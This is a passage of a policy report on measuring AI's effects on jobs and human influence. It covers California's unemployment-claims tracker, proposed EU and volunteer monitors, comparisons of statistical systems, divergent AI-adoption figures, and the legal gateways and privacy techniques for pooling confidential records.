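California's tracker covers much less, but it publishes results every month. People who apply for unemployment insurance in the state choose their last occupation from a list. The California Policy Lab, a research group at the University of California, matches each occupation to scores for its exposure to AI and classes those in the top quarter as highly exposed. The state's Employment Development Department supplies the records under an agreement on privacy and permitted uses. Anyone can download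 the tables.

*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) explains the two exposure scores. OpenAI and academic researchers developed one, which estimates whether a language model could at least halve the time that an occupation's tasks take. The other uses Anthropic's data on how often people do those tasks with Claude, whose users are disproportionately in technology jobs. Neither score shows whether a particular employer used AI. The British institute's prospectus identifies the same weakness in exposure figures and calls for evidence on how firms deploy AI.

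Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026. Highly exposed workers made 30.3% of claims in 2023–2025, against 27.8% in 2017–2019, but the researchers report no statistically significant increase in their share. Changes were clearer within some groups. Claims from highly exposed college graduates rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and claims from highly exposed occupations in the San Francisco Bay Area rose by more than 50%.

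AI may not have caused these increases. Technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring at the time, and the average exposure score of Bay Area claims had begun to rise several months before ChatGPT appeared. Hyman and colleagues think the pandemic is a weaker explanation for claims that stayed high into 2025 and 2026, but they call the tracker a descriptive signal and do not attribute the pattern to AI alone. Route Fifty's *California has started to track AI-related job loss* (2026) also reported that experts advised using the data with caution.

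The researchers also tested whether the tracker could detect layoffs that probably did involve AI. They chose six large employers whose publicly announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs took place between March 2024 and April 2025. Workers at these companies had been filing around 100 claims a week. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, disproportionately among highly exposed workers, and roughly 58% of the affected employees filed within ten weeks.

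The test is good evidence that large layoffs show up quickly in claims data, but not that the tracker can identify their cause. A company that dismissed hundreds of software developers after losing a major customer would produce much the same spike.

AI can also replace people without layoffs. Graduates cannot claim unemployment insurance for jobs they were never hired to do, and self-employed workers are generally ineligible too. Other researchers have found falling employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but the tracker shows no disproportionate rise in young people's claims. Hyman and colleagues do not find this surprising, since younger workers are less likely to claim and may not qualify.

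Seasonal adjustment can change whether even a simple count of claims rises or falls. The September 2026 update in the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) reported a modest increase in seasonally adjusted claims from highly exposed occupations, but the unadjusted figures printed below it fell by 4.4% on one exposure score and 9.1% on the other. The October update used adjusted figures throughout and reported small decreases on both scores. A new index of human influence would therefore need to explain its method alongside every result.

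Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the employment department to launch a dashboard of this kind by 19 August 2026. The department must also summarise, twice a year through 2027, what businesses say about the role of technology in their hiring and workforce decisions (DLA Piper, 2026). These summaries could add some of the information on causes that claims data lack. But the order imposes no new legal obligations on employers (Duane Morris, *California state agencies ordered study impact AI employment*, 2026), so the state will probably have to rely on what businesses choose to tell it.

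Hyman and colleagues call California the first state to track claims in this way. For the United States as a whole, they cite the Budget Lab at Yale, which analysed a federal household survey and found no link between AI exposure and unemployment. In both cases a public agency collects the data and academics interpret it. Academics can more easily publish findings that officials dislike, and the California lab takes sole responsibility for its calculations. The weakness of this arrangement is that foundations, including Russell Sage and Alfred P. Sloan, pay part of the cost of the California work and could later decide to fund something else.

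### A proposed monitor in the EU's employment directorate

In *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs*, Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026) argue for an EU counterpart to the British institute. It would sit in the European Commission's directorate for employment and work with the EU's vocational training agency, Cedefop, and the Commission's AI Office. It would publish live dashboards instead of infrequent reports. Their October 2026 article draws on a workshop in Brussels that June, where economists, civil servants and civil society groups ranked possible measures of labour market change.

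Participants gave priority to four indicators:

- **Vacancies for junior jobs.** These could reveal a fall in hiring that California's claims data would miss.
- **AI exposure and adoption by occupation.** Measuring both would show where AI could do the work and where employers already use it.
- **Changes in firm structure attributable to AI.** For example, a company might remove a layer of managers because software now makes their decisions.
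- **The labour share of GDP.** This is also on Kulveit and colleagues' list.

Firm structure is the most interesting of the four for human influence, because it comes closest to showing who makes decisions. It is probably also the hardest to measure, since companies reorganise for many reasons and someone would have to work out which changes AI had caused. Workshop participants warned that the indicators differ greatly in how reliable their sources are and how confidently anyone can attribute a change to AI.

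Goodger and Wierzbicka point out that evidence on AI adoption now comes from self-reports by individuals and businesses. AI companies have better data on usage, but they benefit when people assume that AI in the workplace is inevitable. They therefore call for laws requiring these companies to give researchers access to the data. This seems the strongest part of the proposal, because it addresses the main weakness of the British agreements, under which each company decides what to share.

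The choice of directorate matters because it affects which changes officials regard as problems. An employment directorate has reason to worry when junior vacancies disappear, while a monitor attached to a strategy for spreading AI might record the same companies as successful adopters. But moving the work to another directorate would not broaden its scope much. The Commission has already committed to an expert group on AI and the labour market, and it wants its monitoring of AI's effects on work to inform a European Skills Intelligence Observatory. With the AI Observatory and the proposed unit, four EU bodies would be following jobs or skills, and none would be specifically tasked with checking whether people can still contest AI decisions.

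### A volunteer dashboard on gradual disempowerment

*Tracking AI Influence*, a volunteer website, is the only one of these monitors built around gradual disempowerment. It gathers recent news and indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and the state. Its introduction mentions companionship, creativity and governance as well as labour, so its intended scope is much closer to what Kulveit and colleagues asked for than the scope of any official body described here.

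The site has no official powers to obtain data and is accountable only to the people who run it. It is also meant to track the influence of AI systems, and more AI influence doesn't necessarily mean less human influence, since people can delegate a great deal and still be able to take it back. A dashboard like this can show journalists and researchers which figures exist, but it can't produce the missing ones.

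### How far jobs data reveal human influence

The official bodies have obtained useful data, but mostly about the economy, and none of them can require AI companies to provide more.

| Body | Scope | Data powers | Answers to | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economics Institute | Productivity, labour markets and growth in the UK | None to compel; voluntary agreements and talks about official data | The Treasury and the science department | Culture, politics and control of AI inside government |
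| European AI Observatory | AI uptake and impact by sector, and labour market changes | Uses published official statistics | The European Commission | Whether people can contest or reverse AI decisions |
| California tracker | Unemployment claims by AI exposure | State claims records, under an agreement | The state for the records; the university lab for the findings | People never hired, most self-employed workers and employers' actual use of AI |
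| Proposed EU unit | AI's effects on the labour market | Would need new access obligations on AI companies | The Commission's employment directorate | Culture and politics |
| *Tracking AI Influence* | AI's influence on the economy, culture and the state | None | Its volunteers | People's remaining ability to take back control |

Monitoring could reasonably start with jobs. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about how much depends on the need for human labour, a lasting fall in the labour share would be among the most important warning signs a monitor could report, and the British institute's work on capital and labour might be more useful than several weaker measures of culture. Economic data also go back many years, so analysts can tell an unusual year from an ordinary one.

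People can lose influence to AI before they lose their jobs, so employment data can fail to show the change. A recruiter who approves a shortlist already filtered by software still has a job and a salary. Users who ask Claude to make value-laden decisions for them do not appear in unemployment claims. California's statewide result is fairly good evidence that AI had not caused mass layoffs there by May 2026, but it provides almost no evidence about how many decisions Californians had handed over to AI.

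A monitor that relied on the labour share could also raise a false alarm. People might choose to work less, live on the proceeds of AI and keep firm control of the government that distributes them. The labour share would fall sharply, but voters could still reverse the arrangement. Telling this case apart from a real loss of influence requires evidence about whether people could take back control of decisions, and none of the official bodies collects it.

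Some of this evidence would be easy to add. The British institute could ask government departments and the companies in its data agreement how often staff reject an AI recommendation, and whether they could still do the work if the system were switched off. Answers from volunteers would not be representative, but they would provide a starting point for later comparisons. Evidence on courts, elections and the media would be much harder to add, because neither the Treasury nor the science department has the expertise to interpret changes in them, and few people would want the Treasury to judge whether voters still had enough influence.

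## Centralised and decentralised statistical systems

Those who monitor AI's effects on jobs rely mostly on data that national statisticians collect. Some countries gather nearly all their official statistics in one office, some spread the work across departments, and others combine the two. Decades of records from these systems show how measurement works when one body does it and when many do. They are only a partial guide to measuring human influence over AI-run systems, because statisticians usually measure things that already have agreed definitions, such as prices and employment.

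### How each system makes its decisions

Canada and the Netherlands each have one main statistical office, Statistics Canada and Statistics Netherlands. Each plans a single programme of work, so it can use the same definition of a small business, for example, in all its surveys. Each designs and tests its own new questions, although in Canada the cabinet has to approve the census questions. Each office gets most of its money from one budget, and ministries can pay for extra work. EU law determines much of what the Dutch office has to measure.

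The United States has 13 principal statistical agencies and many smaller units, spread over several departments. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates GDP, belong to the Commerce Department, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics belongs to the Labor Department. Each agency plans its own programme within what Congress requires, and about half a dozen spending bills fund the agencies. A chief statistician in the White House budget office is responsible for coordinating them. But *The Nation's Data at Risk* (Bowen, Citro and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American Statistical Association, found that this official has few staff and no money for projects that would serve the whole system.

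American agencies need the budget office's approval for new questions. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* filing, the office approved a plan in May 2025 to ask businesses about AI in more detail, on condition that the bureau first test how people understood the questions and then submit the final wording. The questions were in use by that November, which is fairly quick, though the bureau had begun planning before the approval.

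Britain has a mixed system. Departments produced all their own statistics until 1941, when Winston Churchill set up the Central Statistical Office to make the figures more consistent. A merger in 1996 created the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which has over five thousand staff. Departments still employ their own statisticians, sometimes only a handful, and pay for their own surveys. *Independent Review of the UK Statistics Authority* (Lievesley, 2024) explains that a department's chief statistician reports to the department but also answers professionally to the National Statistician. A regulator holds the ONS and the departments to the same code of practice.

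Many users told Lievesley that they could not see how anyone chose what to measure. Lievesley proposed an assembly every three years at which government, businesses, academics and the media would discuss what statistics the country needs. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees both the ONS and the regulator, agreed to hold one, but said that acting on the assembly's proposals would depend on each producer's resources. In *RSS responds to major review of UK Statistics Authority*, the Royal Statistical Society criticised the government for insisting that its own needs should come before the public's. That priority would suit statistics on human influence badly, since the public would have more use for them than ministers would.

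France also has a mixed system. Its national institute, INSEE, is part of the economy ministry and coordinates statistical services inside the other ministries. Before a ministry's statisticians start a new survey, they have to justify it to outsiders. A council of users and producers considers whether the survey is needed, and a committee of experts then examines its design.

### Coherence, speed and cost

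Some problems seem to have little to do with whether a statistical system is centralised. Lievesley consulted statistical offices in several countries, including Canada, France and the Netherlands, and heard about many of the same difficulties: fewer people answering surveys, demands for faster figures, tight budgets and old computer systems.

Bowen and colleagues say the American structure encourages expertise in each subject. Its drawback is that agencies depend on data they do not control. To estimate personal income, the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses 17 datasets from five statistical agencies, 21 from 15 other federal agencies and six from outside government. In 2025 it could not afford the tax data it normally buys from the Internal Revenue Service for its annual update, and neither agency had a budget for sharing the data.

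Shared projects have the same difficulty. To pay for a shared computer system, each agency's parent department has to include its share in its own budget request. Agencies also spend months or years negotiating data-sharing agreements, partly for legal reasons. One exception is the National Secure Data Service, a demonstration project to help agencies share data. Congress authorised it for five years, and one agency manages the money on behalf of all of them.

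*Science and Engineering Indicators*, a report that Congress requires, is probably the nearest American counterpart to a joint report on human influence. One statistical agency writes it with data from many others, on subjects from schools to industrial research. Federal statistical agencies supply half of the datasets, but the part on public attitudes depends almost entirely on private sources. The part on schools relies heavily on the education statistics agency, which lost nearly all its staff in early 2025. An agency that relies on others for most of its data can lose part of its report because of cuts in a department it doesn't control. A report on human influence would be more vulnerable to such losses because it would need private data on media and AI use.

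Britain's central statistical office, the ONS, responded quickly to the pandemic. It set up a survey of coronavirus infections in 2020, and some foreign statistical offices used the data because their own countries had none. But the ONS did not control the survey's budget, and the survey stopped in March 2023 after the UK Health Security Agency withdrew its funding. A smaller survey later replaced it. Lievesley also warned that money from other departments could distort the ONS's priorities. A dedicated observatory that relied on ministries to pay for each survey could therefore lose a long-running series when one ministry stopped paying.

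A central office has not made UK figures fully consistent either. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland keep some records, including health records, in ways that make comparison difficult. The UK government's *Government response to the Independent Review of the UK Statistics Authority* adds that the four nations' statistical agencies have very unequal resources. Common definitions would not help much if some agencies lacked the means to apply them.

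Large offices can also struggle to use new methods. In 2016 Statistics Netherlands set up a centre for big data outside its central office, and it lets staff bid for money and time to experiment. The ONS created a similar unit, the Data Science Campus, but Lievesley found that its projects often had little effect on the regular statistics because its small teams worked too far from the people who produced them. A new unit for measuring human influence could have the same problem if it developed indicators that no existing survey team had agreed to collect.

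### The proposal to merge American agencies

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed merging the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Axios' *Trump cuts threaten jobs, inflation data collection* (2025) reported that people had discussed the idea for decades and that former officials saw some merit in it. But the Commerce Department's budget request gave no timeline or process for the merger, according to The Census Project's *Department of Commerce Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Census Budget Details* (2025). The effort appeared to have stalled by December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *BLS Poised to Get Slight Funding Increase, Stay Within Labor* (2026) reported that a bipartisan budget deal in January 2026 was set to keep the Bureau of Labor Statistics in the Labor Department with $708.5 million, slightly more than the year before. The proposal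 still appeared in the American Statistical Association's *FY27 Statistical Agency Budget Developments* (2026) in April 2026.

A merged agency could set one definition of AI use, put it in surveys of both businesses and households, and publish the results together. But it would still depend on data from agencies outside the merger. For example, the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates personal income using data from five other statistical agencies and 15 non-statistical agencies. Only two of these, both statistical agencies, would join the merged agency.

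Merging would probably also lead experienced staff to leave. When the Bureau of Economic Analysis moved about nine miles to share a site with the Census Bureau, its usual attrition rate of 6–7% roughly doubled for two years. A year after the move, a quarter of its workforce had worked there for less than two years. A merger would change more than the agencies' location, and it would come after most American statistical agencies had already lost 20–30% of their staff. The American Statistical Association still described them as vulnerable in mid-2026, though most kept publishing their regular figures.

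American statisticians also faced political pressure, even though they work in separate agencies. In August 2025, the administration fired the Commissioner of Labor Statistics over accusations that Bowen and colleagues call unfounded.

### The British labour force survey

In October 2023 the ONS suspended the series from its Labour Force Survey, the household survey behind Britain's unemployment rate. The Bank of England, the government's budget forecasters, companies and researchers all use ONS economic statistics, so a problem at one office affected them all.

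The Labour Force Survey failed for mostly mundane reasons. *Independent Review by Sir Robert Devereux KCB, June 2025* traces them to an underspend in 2021–22. To avoid another, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) let some teams spend faster than their budgets for the following year permitted. They spent so much that the ONS had to make cuts across the organisation, including to household surveys that had not been part of the plan. With too few interviewers, it ended an expansion of the survey that dated from the pandemic, and the survey failed almost immediately afterwards.

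Response rates had already been falling, and Lievesley had suggested looking into making the survey compulsory. Devereux puts most of the blame on the ONS's leaders, who had favoured new projects over routine statistics and were reluctant to hear bad news. One project, a service for linking government data, had a budget of £178 million over three years, but few analysts outside the ONS used it. Staff described a recent budget round as close to "equal shares of misery".

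An observatory of human influence would also be tempted to favour new measures over long-running ones. A new index of AI persuasion would attract more interest than the twentieth year of a survey about who makes decisions at work, but the survey would be better at showing slow change.

The United States came close to a similar problem. In June 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that it would have to cut the sample of its household survey by 6% for lack of money. Congress provided an extra $6 million, and the cut did not happen. The shortage was public before it did any damage because the bureau has a separate budget, whereas the ONS's shortage was within a larger internal budget. This visibility is an advantage of separate agencies, though a central office could get much of it by publishing what it spends on each major survey.

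Having many agencies does not provide a second household survey, however. Census Bureau interviewers conduct the American survey for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and staff losses at the Census Bureau have already disrupted it. In either country, a ministry, a university and an observatory that all used the same labour survey would be exposed to a common-cause failure, in which several monitors miss the same thing for the same reason. The ONS filled its gap for a time with estimates based on payroll tax and benefit records. Those records remained available when the survey failed because they are collected for other purposes, but payroll records leave out the self-employed.

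Central statistical offices also depend on data from other public bodies. Incorrect data from the Department for Transport and the tax authority caused errors in British price and trade statistics. Devereux found that stretched ONS teams were slow to notice and correct mistakes in the data they received.

A single office is easier to hold responsible. Devereux published the review on 26 June 2025, and by 7 July the Cabinet Office (2025) had accepted its findings and begun looking for a second senior official to run the ONS day to day. The American Statistical Association made 15 recommendations for improving the American system in 2024, and Congress and the agencies have carried out very few of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the United States, because the British government had commissioned the Devereux review, while the American Statistical Association was an outsider. But many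 of the American recommendations also needed action from several agencies or from Congress, so no single official could accept them all.

### Three figures for AI use

In late 2026, published figures on the spread of AI at work differed widely. The Census Bureau found that 25.0% of US business establishments used AI, as reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Gallup found that 53% of US employees used it at work at least a few times a year, as reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit. Taken at face value, the Census Bureau and McKinsey figures would mean that AI affected profits at a larger share of companies than used it.

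All three figures could be accurate because they describe different things. Results for firms and workers differ largely because most American firms are small, while most Americans work for larger ones. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, shows that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ only about 27% of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. These larger firms are also more likely to use AI. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Census Bureau, 2026) reports that 37% of them used it, compared with between 17% and 20% of all firms at the time.

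In a hypothetical economy, 95 firms have 10 workers each and five firms have 500 each. All five large firms and 15 of the small ones use AI, so a survey of firms would show 20% using it. But those firms employ 2,650 of the 3,450 workers, so 77% of workers have an employer that uses AI. If half the workers at those firms use it themselves, a survey of workers would show 38% using it.

Real surveys in late 2025 showed nearly the same pattern. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI, a Federal Reserve survey of executives found that firms using it employed 78% of the workforce, and a household survey found that 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs.

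Allen thinks differences in samples and units probably explain most of the variation. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weighted the Census Bureau's survey by employment, and the share rose only from 18% to 32%. That accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Bureau's figure and the executives'. Allen's other explanations may therefore matter more than the note suggests. Executives may count uses that a small business owner would consider too trivial to report, or may want to seem up to date.

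Question wording also has a large effect. Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used AI only to write advertisements could truthfully say no. In November the bureau began asking about "any of its business functions", and the measured share rose from about 10% to 17%. Among manufacturers, it more than doubled. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the overall increase to the new wording.

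The share of employees who count as AI users depends heavily on how often someone has to use AI to be counted. Gallup's 53% falls to 16% if only daily users count. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a weekly rate of 28% from another study involving Gallup, and *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a monthly rate of 45%.

| Figure | Who it describes | What counts |
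|---|---|---|
| 25%, reported by Lichtenberg | US business establishments | Use in any business function |
| 32%, from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | US firms, weighted by employment | Use in any business function |
| 78%, reported by Allen | US firms, weighted by employment | Use of AI, according to executives |
| 53%, reported by Kemp | US employees | Use at work at least a few times a year |
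| 45%, from Lazer and colleagues | US workers, including the self-employed | Use for work at least monthly |
| 28%, reported by Chalfant | US employees | Use at least weekly |
| 37%, from McKinsey | Companies in McKinsey's survey | Any reported effect on operating profit |

McKinsey's figure is the hardest to compare with the others. It measures a result of using AI, and it depends on respondents' judgement of whether AI changed their company's profit. The sample also differs. About 2,000 people in 105 countries answered the 2025 edition, many of them at very large companies. More than half of American firms have fewer than five employees, so a survey like this is a poor guide to the typical American firm.

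### What a common standard would fix

Europe already has a common standard for measuring whether firms use AI. In a survey that Eurostat coordinates across 32 countries, firms with at least ten employees report whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies. The Netherlands can take part with its single statistical office and France with its mixed system, so countries can share a definition without centralising their statistics.

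A similar agreement in the United States would remove some of the confusion. Surveys could use the same wording and time period, and publish results both by number of firms and by number of workers. Bowen and colleagues also want the American agencies to agree on definitions of AI applications. Shared questions would improve international comparisons too. The St. Louis Fed economists estimated that about 34% of American firms would have reported using AI in early 2025 if their uses had followed the European pattern. This is twice the share measured with the revised American question later that year, and without a shared question we cannot tell how much of the difference is real.

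Firms could still decline to answer surveys under a common standard. According to the National Academies, the Census Bureau's survey had a response rate of around 10% when it included one set of extra AI questions. About 117,000 businesses still replied, but even a sample that large can be biased if firms that use AI are more or less willing to respond than others. In late 2025, 10–11% of respondents did not know whether their firm used AI. Surveys of firms would also still give different results from surveys of workers, and should, because a firm can use AI when most of its staff do not.

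If every survey uses the same question, a flaw in its wording can also affect all of them. Several early researchers took the Census Bureau's low figures as a sign that AI was spreading slowly among firms. They had reason to doubt this because 35–40% of workers reported using AI, while only 5–7% of firms did. If every survey had used the bureau's original wording, the researchers would have had no conflicting figure to alert them to the problem. It seems safer to add one common question to each survey and let statisticians keep their own.

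The standard would also need updating as AI changed. The Census Bureau's new wording was an improvement, but it prevents direct comparison of the 25% figure with those from before November 2025. Statisticians can reduce this problem by asking the old and new questions side by side for a year. A monitor of human influence could judge its figures only against earlier ones, so this overlap would be worth paying for.

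Even consistent figures on AI use would not show who makes decisions. Kemp reports that most people who use AI frequently notice no change in their mental effort. This is slightly more informative, but people may not notice when they stop checking AI's work. Existing surveys of firms and workers could also include a question on how often staff overrule AI, but this would first require agreed wording and ongoing funding.

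## Legal barriers to pooling confidential data

Even with better survey questions, the data would remain split across agencies. For example, a researcher might want to know whether firms that let AI make hiring decisions go on to pay workers a smaller share of their income. A statistics office might hold the firms' answers about AI, an unemployment insurance agency their payrolls, and the tax authority their profits. Published totals would not settle the question, because even if AI use rose and the labour share fell in the same industry, the fall might have happened entirely at firms that don't use AI. The researcher would need records matched firm by firm, and an official who hands them over may be committing a crime unless a legal gateway permits it.

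### American law on census and tax records

Title 13, the US census law, lets the Census Bureau use the data it collects only for statistics. Only sworn staff may see individual answers, and the bureau may not publish anything that identifies a person or business. The Census Bureau's *Title 13* gives the maximum penalty for wrongful disclosure as a $5,000 fine and five years in prison. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025), courts cannot admit census reports as evidence without the consent of the people or businesses concerned.

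The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information* (section 6103 of the tax code) makes tax records confidential "except as authorized by this title", so permission in some other law is not enough. The code does authorise disclosure for statistics, but it treats the three main economic agencies very differently, as the American Economic Association's *Data Synchronization* (2023) describes.

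| Agency | Business tax records it can use | Main sources for its business figures |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | All types of business | Tax filings, its own surveys and industry codes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis | Corporations only | Corporate tax data, some surveys of its own and published totals from the other two |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | None | State unemployment insurance records and its own surveys |

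The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 (CIPSEA) lets the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics share business data for statistical purposes. They must first sign a written agreement that lists the data, the purpose and the people who may see the data. However, under the U.S. Code's *Statistical Efficiency*, this sharing does not alter an agency's duties under other statutes, so the tax code's restrictions stayed in force. CIPSEA's supporters knew that Congress would also have to amend the tax code, which it has not done.

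The Evidence Act, which became law in January 2019, created a much broader gateway. Any agency must provide data, as far as practicable, when a statistical agency asks for them to develop evidence. The main exception is for data that another statute forbids the agency to share, leaving it no discretion. Section 6103 appears to be such a statute, so the broadest American gateway probably does not cover tax records either.

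Only statistical agencies and units have the right to ask, so an observatory of human influence would also need that status. OMB's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), a rule from the White House budget office, would then require it to use what it received only for statistical purposes. It could not pass a firm's answers to a regulator. This would restrict a dedicated observatory very little, since it has no power to regulate, but it would be awkward for a regulator that also took on the monitoring.

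### Two lists of American employers

The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics each keep a list of the country's employers and draw survey samples from it. Each list covered about 8 million workplaces when the National Academies' *Improving Business Statistics Through Interagency Data Sharing* (2006) compared them. An early comparison, Searson's *The Business Establishment List ‐ Standard Statistical Establishment List Comparison Project*, described the lists as similar in content, costly for both agencies and burdensome for firms with several sites.

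In November 2012 the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began exchanging selected data on companies with several sites, according to the Census Bureau's *Improving the Business Register through Data‐Sharing* (2014). BLS slides from 2019 list about 3 million industry codes a year among the Census Bureau's uses of BLS data. The Census Bureau can use these data to check its own list of businesses, but it can share very little in return. It works out its industry codes partly from tax filings, and most of its business data are mixed with tax data, so BLS is not allowed to see them.

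The lists can differ widely, as they did for the semiconductor industry. For 2021, the Census Bureau counted 781 establishments with 95,400 employees, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,912 with 185,000. Between 2018 and 2021, the number of establishments fell by 21 on one list and rose by 143 on the other. Soon afterward, Congress committed $52 billion to the industry under the CHIPS and Science Act.

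The disagreement also affects other statistics. To estimate productivity by industry, government statisticians divide output figures from the Census Bureau by employment figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. For semiconductors, that would mean dividing the output of 781 establishments by the workforce of 1,912 establishments. If the Census Bureau's list were correct, measured productivity would be about half its true level. The American Economic Association cites an estimate that the two agencies may classify an establishment differently up to 30% of the time.

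Inconsistent industry codes would cause problems for a monitor of human influence as soon as it looked at individual industries. They have little effect on the national labour share, because a factory listed under the wrong industry still counts in the total. But if an industry's wages include factories that its output leaves out, its labour share looks too high and will fall when someone corrects the codes. An analyst could easily mistake that fall for a sign that AI was displacing workers.

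There is good evidence that sharing helps. An earlier law let the same three agencies share data on foreign-owned companies, and detailed coverage grew from 135 industries to more than 800 without asking the companies any extra questions. The American Economic Association's *Proposal to Amend the U.S. Tax Code* (2024) supports modestly extending this sharing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would get basic tax information about businesses, such as their names, industries, employment, sales and total wages, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis would get the returns of partnerships and larger sole proprietorships. According to the proposal, these gains would require no increase in government spending. That seems optimistic, since the association expected in a paper a year earlier that the agencies would need substantial time and resources to combine their lists.

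The Treasury Department's *Authorize Limited Sharing of Business Tax Return Information* (2021) proposed a similar change, and the department repeated the request in later years. A bill to make the change, *H.R. 10546* (2024), was introduced on 20 December 2024 but went no further than the House committee that handles tax law. In September 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still allowed this kind of disclosure only to the Commerce Department, which left out the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

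The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) are still negotiating data sharing, although both belong to the Commerce Department and CIPSEA has permitted them to share since 2002. In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed to give BEA more business data and invited public comment, as the Census State Data Centers (2026) announced. Comments closed on 23 November, according to PolicyRisk's *Census Bureau Surveys Workforce Training Programs*. The Census Project's *FRN on Census Bureau Data Sharing with BEA* (2026) describes a second notice, which covers company-level answers to voluntary surveys. Moving the Bureau of Labor Statistics into the department, as the Trump administration proposed, would not by itself have given it access to tax records, because the tax code specifies which bureaus may receive them.

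### British and European gateways

Britain also treats tax records separately. The Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005 bars staff at HMRC, the tax authority, from disclosing the information it holds except for purposes the law allows, and an official who wrongly reveals a taxpayer's information can go to prison for up to two years. The Digital Economy Act 2017 created several legal gateways to share data for statistics and research, including one from HMRC to the country's statisticians. Parliament changed data protection law in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but left these gateways in place.

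The 2017 Act gives the UK Statistics Authority, which acts through the ONS, more power than any American statistical agency has over other agencies' tax data. The Authority can ask government departments for data, and if a department refuses, it can put the request and the reply before Parliament. It can also require data from other public bodies and from all but small businesses. So while the AI Economics Institute depends on voluntary agreements with AI companies, statisticians elsewhere in the British government may already have the legal power to demand some of the same figures. They could use this power only if they needed the data for official statistics, and it might be hard to enforce against a company that keeps its records abroad. It would still be worth trying before writing a new law.

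Under a separate gateway for research, public bodies may release records to accredited researchers for approved projects once the identifying details have been removed. They are not required to do so, and a reluctant department can decline. The gateway also excludes bodies that only provide health services or adult social care, so a study of whether hospital staff still overrule AI recommendations would need permission by some other route.

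In the EU, Regulation 223/2009 reserves confidential statistical data for statistics and, under strict conditions, scientific research. National statistical offices and Eurostat may share this data with each other when they need it to produce European statistics. An amendment that took effect in December 2024 lets them request data that companies hold, subject to conditions such as necessity and proportionality, and supports data sharing that uses privacy-protecting technology. These rights belong to the statistical authorities, so the European AI Observatory does not acquire them by being part of the European Commission, just as a US government department does not acquire the Census Bureau's.

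The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts pooling, but only for data about people. Under its basic rule, an organisation should not reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Statistics and research count as compatible if there are suitable safeguards, so the GDPR is often a smaller obstacle than officials assume. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that records with codes in place of names are not necessarily personal data for every organisation that holds them. Their status depends partly on whether the organisation could identify the people. An observatory that received coded records without the key might therefore have lighter duties than the office that kept the key.

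### Analysing records without handing them over

Statisticians can answer questions from confidential records in several ways that limit what anyone sees. Most of these methods still require a legal gateway, but they can make legislators and agencies more willing to grant one.

**Secure research centres** are the most flexible. In the United States, researchers can work with detailed confidential records in a Federal Statistical Research Data Center and run almost any analysis their project needs. They first have to pass a background check, give fingerprints and get the project approved. The Congressional Research Service puts the expected wait at 12 to 24 weeks, or longer if a state or local government also has to agree. That would be tolerable for an annual report with standing approval, but too long for a team trying to follow up a surprising monthly figure. Agencies can also stop taking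 part for a while. The *SAP Annual Report 2025* from NCSES, which reports on the application system, lists "agency pauses" among that year's challenges.

**Record linkage without names** replaces each identifier with a code. If the tax authority and a survey office run firms' taxpayer numbers through the same scrambling formula with the same secret key, each firm gets the same code in both files. A third party can then match the codes without knowing which firm is which. American taxpayer numbers have only nine digits, so if the formula used no secret key, anyone who knew it could scramble all billion possible numbers and look up every firm in the file.

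Linkage works well when both agencies hold the same reliable identifying number, but less well with names and addresses, because "Smith Ltd" and "Smith Limited" produce unrelated codes unless someone has standardized the files first. Missed matches are rarely random. People who move often or change their names are more likely to drop out of the linked data, and they may be the ones whose influence is shrinking. Codes also cannot reconcile records when two agencies divide a company into different establishments, which is a large part of the problem with the American lists.

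**Computation on encrypted shares** lets organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Suppose three ministries want to know how many AI decisions their staff overturned in total, but none wants to reveal its own figure. A ministry with 120 overturned decisions splits the number into three random-looking parts, say 310, −250 and 60, and sends one part to each of three computers run by different organisations. The other ministries do the same. Each computer adds up its parts, and adding the three sums gives the total. Real systems use arithmetic on remainders, so that a single part reveals nothing. Nobody learns a ministry's figure unless all three operators collude.

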